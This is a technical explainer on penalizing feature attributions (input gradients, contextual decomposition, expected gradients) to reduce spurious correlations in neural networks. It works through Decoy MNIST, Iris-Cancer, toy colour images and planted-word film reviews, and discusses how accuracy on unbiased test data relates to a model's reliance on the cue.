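# Penalizing attributions to remove spurious correlations, and what accuracy on unbiased data shows

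## Spurious correlations, attributions and the biased-training test

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows, which mostly stand on grass in photographs. A network can learn to detect the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The grass is the cue, an irrelevant feature that is correlated with the label. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that people intend the network to use.

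One group of remedies adds a penalty to the training loss. An explanation method scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and the penalty grows with the score of the spurious cue. Researchers usually test these remedies by training on data that contain the spurious correlation and measuring accuracy on data that do not. Higher accuracy is encouraging, but it is less clear how much it shows about whether the network still uses the cue.

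Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from ones that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

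### One odd word in the positive reviews

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) built training data for a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. They inserted the word "text" at a random position in each positive review and "video" in each negative one, which gave sentences like "it avoids the obvious with text humour and lightness".

The rule "positive if the review contains 'text'" is right on every training example. Judging sentiment is harder because reviewers hedge, use irony and praise the actors in bad films, so a network that weighs the adjectives will make mistakes that the one-word rule avoids. Nothing in the loss favours the harder rule, and the network may learn little of it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the output score equals the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so once the word alone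 pushes predictions close to 1 and 0, little gradient remains for learning sentiment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that networks tend to rely on a cue when the core features are noisier than the cue, as they plainly are here.

Ordinary testing misses the problem because it usually splits one data set at random into training and test parts. The positive test reviews therefore also contain "text", and the one-word rule scores 100% again. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with a toy data set of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules (shape, number of white pixels, and location) solve this data, and testing on data from the same source cannot show which one a model learned. A small fully connected network did very well on new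 images of this kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the locations.

Spurious words like these also occur in data where nobody planted them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The word "Posting", part of the message header, occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages but only 57.3% on web pages on the same subjects, not far above chance. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the features that would not generalise, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that generalised worse.

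### Four families of attribution

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to a prediction, according to a given explanation method. The choice of method matters because different methods compute quite different things.

*Input gradients* are the derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature, evaluated at a given input. A large value means a small change in the feature would change the output. For text, the derivative is taken with respect to the vector that represents each word, because a word itself cannot be changed by a small amount.

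*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, follow a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say, or zeros in place of the words) to the actual input $x$, and accumulate the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

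The scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Plain gradients do not have this property.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional image networks. It uses a late layer, where each "feature map" records where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The resulting heat map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks, so it can identify a region but not a single pixel.

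*Perturbation methods* change the input and record how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME deletes random subsets of the words (or greys out patches of an image), collects the model's predictions on these altered copies, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

Computing time largely decides which of these methods can go into a training loss, because every example needs a new explanation at every step. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed LIME at 1.54 seconds per handwritten-digit image and input gradients at 0.000045 seconds. They optimised neither method, so the figures are only rough, but input gradients were more than ten thousand times faster.

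### The penalized loss, and who supplies the mask

Rieger and colleagues write the general loss as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \underbrace{L(f_\theta(X), y)}_{\text{prediction error}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{L_{\text{expl}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X)}_{\text{explanation error}}$$

Here $f_\theta(X)$ are the predictions, $y$ the labels, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ the current network's attributions, and $\text{expl}_X$ the attributions the user wants. The wanted attribution for a cue is zero, so the user only has to provide a mask marking the features the model should ignore. The explanation error then becomes an attribution penalty, which measures the attribution inside the mask, for example by summing the squared attributions there. In the running example, the mask is 1 at the word "text" and 0 at every other word. The penalty of Ross and colleagues (RRR) uses input gradients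 as the attributions, and that of Rieger and colleagues (CDEP) uses a contribution score computed in the forward pass.

Ross and colleagues argue for shrinking the wrong attributions rather than enlarging the right ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and it should be small far from the decision boundary. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) add in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that people find it easier to say which reason is wrong than which is right, and that rewarding the right region does not necessarily stop the spurious cue from influencing the model.

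If the penalty strength λ is too small, the network keeps the one-word rule. If λ is far too large, the prediction error hardly affects training, and Ross and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing. The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. But if the validation reviews contain "text" too, moving away from the one-word rule can only lower that accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size, and report that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

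Whoever makes the mask has to know, or at least suspect, what the cue is. Rieger and colleagues say that marking every example by hand can be "very expensive", and they mostly used rules instead. For an inserted word, the rule is a one-line text search. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, also note that a program can produce the masks if the cue occurs systematically or is easy to recognise. Masking only some of the examples may be enough. On a toy data set of small coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch from one rule to another, and only 50 when they put annotated examples into every training batch.

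A model can also draw the masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a second network to mark the regions that the classifier *should* use, and compares these learned masks with cruder substitutes. The learned masks gave the best results on the paper's image data sets, but even using plain pixel brightness as the mask did better than training with no explanation term. This is a reason for caution, because accuracy can go up under a mask that has no particular connection to the task.

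In the running example, a person who can write the rule for the mask could more simply delete the word and train as usual. Ross and colleagues defend the softer approach of penalizing attributions because annotations may be imprecise, so deletion could throw away useful information. Experimenters use artificial examples because they know exactly what the cue is and can control it, which is rarely true of a natural cue.

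*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also uses a loss that constrains attribution maps, in this case to keep them stable when an image is geometrically transformed. *GridVQA-X* (2026) instead trains two models to answer questions about images, one tied to the correct image regions and one that exploits planted spurious correlations, to provide known cases for testing explanation methods.

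### Cue absent, cue random, cue reversed

In an unbiased test set, the cue no longer predicts the label. There are two ways to build one, and there is also a harsher variant in which the cue points to the wrong label. The same model can get very different scores on these three test sets. We assume two classes of equal size.

- *Cue absent.* No test review contains "text". A model that uses only the cue labels every review negative and scores 50%.
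- *Cue random.* A coin toss decides for each test review whether it contains "text". A model that uses only the cue is right half the time and again scores 50%.
- *Cue reversed.* Every negative test review contains "text" and no positive one does. A model that uses only the cue is always wrong and scores 0%.

Researchers randomize, remove or reverse the misleading cue in their test data, sometimes using more than one of these methods in the same paper. Ross and colleagues gave the grey squares beside their test digits random shades, and in another experiment removed the misleading columns from a table of measurements. Rieger and colleagues reversed the cue in their digits by inverting the colours, but tested their skin-cancer classifier on images without the patches that served as a cue. Scores on digits and reviews are also not directly comparable, because chance accuracy is 10% with ten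 digits and 50% with two classes of review.

The choice matters most for a model that uses both the cue and the core features, which is probably the common case after a penalty has partly reduced the model's reliance on the cue. For example, a classifier might score the wording of a review between −3 and +3, always with the correct sign, add 5 if the word "text" is present, and answer "positive" when the total is above zero. It gets a review wrong only when the review is negative and contains "text", so its accuracy is 100% when the cue is absent, 75% when the cue is random, and 50% when the cue is reversed.

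### Attribution, accuracy and reliance

That classifier scores perfectly on cue-free reviews, yet inserting the word "text" makes it label any negative review positive. The cue-free test doesn't measure reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when only the cue changes. One can measure reliance directly by adding "text" to each test review, or deleting it if it is already there, and comparing the two predictions. The share of predictions that change is the flip rate. For this classifier it is 50%, because the prediction changes for every negative review and for none of the positive ones.

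Training with a penalty can reduce the attribution to the cue, raise accuracy on unbiased data, and reduce the model's reliance on the cue. Papers often treat one of these changes as proof of the other two, but none of them reliably implies another.

A model can rely entirely on a feature whose attribution is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $x = 0$ stand for a review without the odd word and $x = 2$ for one with it. Adding the word changes the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the input gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. If the mask covers only the reviews that contain the word, a penalty on input gradients is already at its minimum and changes nothing. Integrated gradients from the baseline $x' = 0$ give the word its full score of 1. Bacha and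 George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report a similar problem in real image networks, where conventional attribution methods failed to expose shortcuts based on image patches.

Different attribution methods can give opposite results about whether training reduced attribution to a spurious feature. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on digits with a misleading grey square in the corner and measured what share of each explanation fell on the square. One of their training methods, HINT, rewards attribution to the digit instead of penalizing attribution to the square. It raised accuracy on unbiased digits from 78.9% to 96.6%. With HINT, the share on the square fell from 23.1% to 11.9% when measured with input gradients, but rose from 38.7% to 46.8% when measured with Grad-CAM.

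Reliance can also disappear with no gain in accuracy. If λ is too high, a network may give the same answer to every review, so its flip rate and attributions are zero but it scores only 50%. In a milder failure, a network drops the known cue and picks up another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* raises this problem with the standard evaluation, which measures accuracy on data without the known cue and sometimes compares reliance before and after. For example, if the positive reviews were also longer, and the test reviews kept that pattern, a network that had switched from "text" to length could pass all three tests.

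## Penalizing input gradients: grey squares beside handwritten digits

Later work on attribution penalties usually starts from the input-gradient penalty (RRR), which Ross and colleagues published in 2017. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;+\; \lambda\underbrace{\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{input-gradient penalty}} \;+\; \lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

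Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the input features, which for an image are its pixels. The network gives class $k$ the probability $\hat y_{nk}$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives the correct class more probability. The second is the penalty, where the mask $A$ has $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. For each masked feature, the penalty squares the slope of the summed log probabilities with respect to that feature. An example with an empty mask adds nothing to the penalty, so people don't have to annotate all the data. The third term, weight decay, is a standard way to keep a network's weights small and is unrelated to the cue.

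The selective mask was new. Drucker and LeCun had already penalized the slope with respect to every input in 1992, because this can improve generalization, and called the method "double backpropagation". Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that RRR becomes nearly the same method if the mask covers the whole input.

Gradient descent on a penalty on input gradients needs the derivative of a derivative, which slows training. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) found in *From Hope to Safety* that RRR lengthened training by about 73% for VGG-16, an older image network, and made it between 4 and 13 times as long for EfficientNet-B0, a newer one.

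### Why the penalty shrinks gradients, and where it vanishes

A two-class logistic classifier shows why shrinking irrelevant gradients makes more sense than enlarging relevant ones. It computes $p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the slope of $p$ with respect to a feature with weight $w$ is $p(1-p)w$. For a weight of 2, that slope is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.02 at $p=0.99$. When the classifier is correct and confident, its slopes are therefore close to zero even on the features it uses, and rewarding large slopes would make it less confident. The slope on an irrelevant feature should be zero however confident the classifier is.

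The 2017 penalty uses log probabilities, so its size behaves differently from the slope of $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)w$ and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-pw$. Their sum is $(1-2p)w$, and the penalty on the feature is the square of that. For a cue with weight 2:

| Predicted probability $p$ | Slope of $p$ | Penalty $((1-2p)\cdot 2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
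| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.84 |

The penalty is largest where a small change in the cue hardly moves the prediction, and zero where the prediction moves most. In slides for their 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues describe the summed log probabilities as a "distance from total uncertainty". On that reading, the penalty measures how quickly the network's confidence changes with the cue. Confidence is lowest at $p=0.5$, so a small step in either direction leaves it unchanged to first order.

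But $p=0.5$ is the decision boundary, where a small change in the cue can flip the answer. This matters little for the logistic classifier, because it has a single weight for the cue, and the penalty on confident examples will shrink that weight. A deep network can have different slopes in different regions, so it could be flat in the cue on confident training examples and steep near the boundary. The steep region would add little to the penalty.

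A network can also lower the penalty by becoming less confident. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.75 while the cue's weight stays at 2, the penalty drops from 2.56 to 1.00, but the cross-entropy of a correctly classified example rises only from 0.11 to 0.29. Reducing the weight to zero would bring the penalty to zero, but training isn't guaranteed to do this.

Another problem with ten classes is that their contributions to the gradient can cancel. If $f_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ before the network converts scores to probabilities, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is $\sum_k (1-10\hat y_k)\nabla f_k$. Suppose a network gives "3" and "7" a probability of one half each, and the cue raises the score of "3" exactly as much as it lowers the score of "7". The two contributions then cancel, so the penalty is zero even though the cue decides the answer.

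Dreyer and colleagues point out that a similar cancellation occurs when raw scores are added up, and they reduce it by giving each class a random sign on each example. They tested the choices in their own method, which penalizes gradients at a hidden layer. Summed log probabilities gave less stable results there than raw scores, doing well on X-rays of hands but failing to remove a timestamp cue from photographs. Ross and colleagues had found the sum slightly more stable than the log probability of the predicted class alone, so the best target probably depends on the task.

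Some newer versions avoid part of the problem. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) penalizes the masked gradient of the correct class's raw score. In the logistic example that gradient is $w$, so the penalty is 4 at every $p$, including 0.5.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, keep the summed log probabilities but divide the squared gradient on irrelevant features by the squared gradient on all features, so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by shrinking every gradient. In the logistic example, the factor $(1-2p)^2$ cancels from the ratio and leaves the cue's share of the squared weights, so lower confidence no longer reduces the penalty. Their results on graphs with coloured cue nodes were mostly positive but noisy. For example, accuracy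 for one architecture rose from about 53% to 74%, with a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs.

### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4-by-4-pixel grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square was $255-25y$ for digit $y$, so every "0" had a white square (255) and every "9" had a dark one (30). In the test images, the shades were random. The small network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

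On plain MNIST, this network reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 96% on the test images. On Decoy MNIST, without the penalty, it reached 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When the experimenters masked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same level as on plain digits.

The unpenalized network's 55% accuracy is far above the 10% that a network using only the square would get on random shades, so it must also have learned a good deal about the digits. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the decoy rule is not very simple and the digits are not very hard. To use the square, a network has to find it in one of four corners and tell ten shades apart. The square raised training accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points over plain MNIST, but it lowered test accuracy by 41 points.

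The recovery in accuracy is fairly good evidence that the network relies less on the squares, because the test shades were random. The square pointed to a wrong digit on most test images, so a network that still based many of its answers on the shade could not have scored 96%. A test with the squares removed would have been easier to pass. The accuracy doesn't show how much the shade still moves the probabilities without changing the answer. Ross and colleagues also show gradient maps in which the large values are no longer on the squares, but these are weaker evidence because the penalty acts on those same gradients. A function can be flat at every training point and still use the cue, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also warns that input gradients are unreliable for highly non-linear models.

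The conditions were also favourable, since the masks were exact and covered every training image, and the network was tiny. Dreyer and colleagues applied RRR to larger networks that had learned to associate a timestamp with one class of photographs. With a timestamp on every test image, VGG-16's accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 49.6%, compared with 68.6% on clean images. They fine-tuned it for only ten epochs, so the result is not directly comparable with the digit experiment, but the right mask clearly doesn't guarantee full recovery. Even on digits, the results depend on the set-up, and Heo and colleagues later used a harder variant in which the cue and the digit randomly swap places.

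### Iris-Cancer and the toy colours

Ross and colleagues built a second data set, Iris-Cancer, by joining two classic tables. Each of its 100 rows holds 30 measurements from a breast tumour and 4 from an iris flower, and each diagnosis is paired with its own iris species. The model has to predict the diagnosis, and the flower measurements serve as the spurious cue.

The unpenalized network averaged 92% accuracy on the test rows across 350 random train-test splits. Removing the four flower measurements from those rows lowered its accuracy to 81%. Networks trained with the flower columns masked had almost identical accuracy with and without those measurements.

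This comparison comes closer to measuring reliance on a cue than Decoy MNIST does, because the same network classifies the same rows with and without the cue. But it still compares averages, which would stay the same if equal numbers of predictions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. With about 33 test rows in each split, a few such changes would be easy to miss.

The choice of explanation method mattered here too. In one example from Ross and colleagues, LIME identified only a tumour measurement as important, even though the drop in accuracy proves that the flower features were too. Input gradients did identify them.

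The toy colour experiment instead tests whether a penalty can make a network learn a rule it otherwise would not. The images have 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. Neither is true in class 2, so either rule alone gives perfect accuracy.

Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. With the corners masked, it switched to the top-row rule. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn from data, because the four corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24.

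In their data-efficiency experiment, a network penalized on every pixel except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, while the unpenalized network needed almost 10,000. Penalizing the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Steering a network away from an easy cue can therefore increase the amount of data it needs.

Batch composition probably explains why about 50 annotated examples were enough when every batch included some, while about 1,000 were needed otherwise. Each batch held 256 of the roughly 20,000 images in the data set. If 50 annotated images were scattered at random, about half of the batches would contain none, and training on those batches would lead the network to rely on the corners again.

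The change from one rule to the other was also gradual, and the network used a mixture of both over a wide range of values for λ and for the number of annotated examples. Accuracy cannot reveal this mixture, because every test image satisfies both rules or neither. The evidence for the switch comes entirely from the location of the large gradients, so the toy colour data set provides weaker evidence about reliance than the other two data sets do.

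### Setting λ without unbiased data

Ross and colleagues choose λ so that the two loss terms match in size at the start of training. An untrained network that spreads its guesses evenly over ten digits has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 per image. If the unweighted penalty at that point averaged 0.0023, the rule would give a λ of 1,000, the value they used in most of their experiments. A λ this large is plausible because an untrained network is close to total uncertainty, where the slope of the summed log probabilities, and therefore the penalty, is close to zero.

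The resulting λ doesn't carry over from one task to the next, partly because it depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the squared gradient by about 65,000. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) also matched the sizes of the two terms and arrived at a λ of 10 for RRR on Decoy MNIST, but 0.01 on toy colour images with an added patch that gave away the class.

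Decoy MNIST shows that choosing λ by validation accuracy can fail badly when the validation data share the training data's bias. The unpenalized network reached 99.6% on training images whose squares give away the digit, while the same network reached 98% from plain digits. A validation set with the same telltale squares would therefore favor the unpenalized network, and the search would probably choose a λ near zero, giving a network that gets only 55% when the squares' shades are random.

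In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) conclude that the choice requires information from outside the training distribution. A small unbiased validation set would be enough, and an expert's inspection of the explanations might be too.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that papers introducing new methods often validate on data with plenty of examples that break the spurious correlation. When Delzer and Bender kept the correlation strong in the validation data too, so few such examples remained that tuning became unreliable.

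The matching rule avoids this problem because it uses only the two loss terms, but it has less evidence behind it. Ross and colleagues recommend it because *test* accuracy in their experiments was highest when the two terms were equal, and they could see that only because they had test data without the bias. Someone without such data has to trust that the same holds on the new task.

### Find-another-explanation

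All of this assumes that somebody can say where the cue is. For cases where nobody can, Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which makes its own masks. It first trains a network with no mask and computes that network's input gradients on the whole training set. In each example, it then masks every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one (often 0.67, which typically marked 2–5% of the features). A second network trains under this mask, so it has to find other features. The method adds the features with large gradients in the second network to the mask for a third, and so on, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. This produces a series of networks that should be accurate for different reasons, and an expert can inspect them and pick one.

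On the toy colours, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, with both rules penalized, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the first network learned the grey squares, and the second recovered the accuracy for plain digits without anyone having identified the squares for it. On Iris-Cancer, too, the later networks did worse on the training rows and better on the test rows without flowers. The outcome was less clear on newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, where test accuracy was unstable from one network to the next.

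The procedure works when the first network concentrates its gradients on the cue. If it spreads them over the cue and the core features, the mask will cover both. Ross gives an example with two input features, which are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either a vertical or a horizontal boundary would separate the classes, but the first network learns a diagonal one, which depends on both features, so the mask immediately covers both. In Decoy MNIST, the last networks in the series began to use the grey squares again in some cases.

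Ross's remedy is to train the networks at the same time and penalize the similarity of their input gradients, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(v,u) = \frac{(v\cdot u)^2}{(v\cdot v)(u\cdot u)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. In the two-feature example, a pair of networks trained with this penalty found the vertical boundary and the horizontal one.

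Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, used the same measure for groups of networks that vote together. They trained on the half of each data set nearest the centre and tested on the outer half. On a radar data set, the group had a 0.96 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starting points. On a sonar data set, the group showed no gain.

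Teney and colleagues used a related penalty to train 32 models in parallel on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit and did no better than chance on the other three pictures. The penalty led the models to learn patterns that those networks had ignored.

However, *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) shows that two ideal classifiers can use statistically independent factors and still have overlapping input gradients, for instance because both factors affect the same inputs. In that case, the similarity penalty would push a network away from the solution it is meant to find. It is also unclear how widely penalizing similarity between models helps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used a different measure of similarity and improved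 on ordinary ensembles with larger image networks, but its diversity losses did not appear to help language models.

Even when a series contains a good network, someone has to recognize it. On Decoy MNIST, the second network stood out because the squares in the test images had random shades. On images with the original squares, the first network would have looked at least as good.

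## Penalizing the contribution of pixel groups: digits whose colour gives away the class

In Decoy MNIST, a mask can cover the grey square and leave the digit alone. No mask can isolate the cue when it is the digit's own colour, because the same pixels carry the colour and form the shape. Rieger and colleagues tested their penalty, CDEP, on such digits. CDEP shrinks the contribution of a chosen group of inputs, computed with contextual decomposition, whereas RRR shrinks the slope of the output with respect to each masked pixel.

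### Splitting every layer's output in two

Contextual decomposition starts from a group of inputs that the user picks, such as the pixels of a patch or the words of a phrase. It follows the network's computation from input to output and splits each layer's result into β, the part due to the group, and γ, the rest. The two always add up to the layer's result. At the input, β is the image with every pixel outside the group set to zero, and γ is the image with the group's pixels set to zero. At the last layer, β is the group's contribution to each class's score.

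Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, devised the method for LSTMs, a type of network that reads text word by word. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended it to image networks. Each kind of layer needs its own rule. A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$, so the rule multiplies β and γ by $W$ separately, which gives $u = W\beta$ and $v = W\gamma$, and shares out the bias in proportion to the sizes of $u$ and $v$:

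$$\beta_{\text{new}} = u + \frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}\,b \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{|v|}{|u| + |v|}\,b$$

For example, if the group contributes 2 to a unit, the other inputs contribute −3 and the bias is 0.5, the group gets two fifths of the bias, so β is 2.2 and γ is −2.7.

For a ReLU, the rule applies the function to β alone and assigns whatever is left to γ:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(\beta) \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \beta_{\text{new}}$$

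LSTMs are harder because they multiply their stored state by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of it is kept. This multiplies contributions from a phrase by contributions from its context, and the product can't be neatly divided between the two. Murdoch and colleagues write each gate as a sum of contributions from its inputs, averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be added, and then multiply out the sums. Products that involve the phrase but no outside word go to β, and those that involve any outside word go to γ.

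Other rules are possible. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 such products in each update of the LSTM's state, of which the original rule assigns five to β. In a sentence like "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the verb is due. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also count some products of phrase and context towards β. So β depends partly on a convention for assigning interactions, and it needn't match the effect of removing the group.

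### A unit that is switched off

In a single ReLU unit with no bias, β can be nonzero even when the gradient is zero. Suppose the cue contributes 2 and the core features −3. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero. A slight change in the cue leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero too. But β is ReLU(2) = 2, and γ is 0 − 2 = −2. The table adds two variants.

| Cue | Core features | Output | Output without the cue | Slope with respect to the cue | β |
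|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the example in the first row, a penalty on input gradients does not change the weight that connects the cue to this unit, whereas a penalty on β lowers it. This could matter for a new image in which the core features contribute −1, as in the second row, because the original weight would let the cue switch the unit on. CDEP can therefore reduce a use of the cue that does not occur on the training image. However, β does not measure how much the output depends on the cue, since deleting the cue in the first row would leave the output at zero.

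The third row shows a weakness of CDEP. The cue suppresses the unit, and deleting the cue would raise the output from 1 to 3. But β is zero and stays zero if the weight changes slightly, so the penalty does not act on this unit. The input gradient does reflect the cue here. Each penalty misses some cases that the other covers.

The averaging rule that Murdoch and colleagues used for gates would give the cue a score of 1 in the first row, because the cue adds 2 if it comes before the core features and nothing if it comes after them. Singh and colleagues dropped that rule for ReLUs because, in deep image networks, it gave unrealistically large scores to places that should not have influenced the prediction. They found that the change made little difference in their small networks for digits and film reviews.

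### The CDEP objective

Rieger and colleagues put β into the general penalized loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy over examples $i$ and classes $c$. In the second term, $S$ is a group of input features, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is its contribution on example $i$, and $\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}$ is the contribution the user wants, which is zero for a cue. A softmax first converts the scores to probabilities, which are easier to compare with the user's targets.

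The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for a sum of absolute values, whereas RRR sums squares. The derivative of a square shrinks with the score, from 4 at a score of 2 to 0.2 at a score of 0.1. The derivative of an absolute value is 1 at both scores, so the pull towards zero doesn't weaken as the score gets small.

CDEP also avoids the second derivatives that RRR needs. It computes β in a forward pass, using multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so backpropagation only has to differentiate it once.

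### Expected gradients

The study also included a penalty on *expected gradients*, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced. Integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Expected gradients use the training data as baselines and average over them:

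$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line from $x'$ to $x$. Integrated gradients typically require 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per explanation, which is too slow for training. Erion and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

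Expected gradients can also give the cue a nonzero score when the unit is off. In the first row of the table above, suppose the random baseline is an example where the cue contributes 0 and the core features contribute 1. The unit is on for the first half of the line from the baseline to the example in the table, so the cue gets a score of 1.

### Is it cheaper?

Avoiding second derivatives did not make CDEP faster on Decoy MNIST. Rieger and colleagues measured these costs with batches of 64 images:

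| | Unpenalized | RRR | CDEP | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per epoch | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Peak graphics memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.046 |

CDEP took about 50% longer than RRR and used the most memory, although the same paper describes its memory use as much lower than that of gradient-based methods. The claimed advantage applies mainly when the early layers of a pre-trained network are frozen and only the last few are trained. In the frozen layers, β and γ for a given image do not change during training, so one can compute them once and store them. Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers of their skin-cancer classifier.

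In a later version of their paper, Erion and colleagues dispute the wider claim. They trained all layers of VGG-16 on the same skin images and found that RRR and expected gradients were faster than CDEP and used less memory. With CDEP, only four images per batch fit on their graphics card. They attribute its reported speed to the freezing and precomputing, and say it should be efficient when the user penalizes a few groups of features and retrains only part of the network. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, nevertheless repeat that CDEP is "often orders of magnitude faster" than recent gradient-based methods. The measurements support this only for partly frozen networks, if at all.

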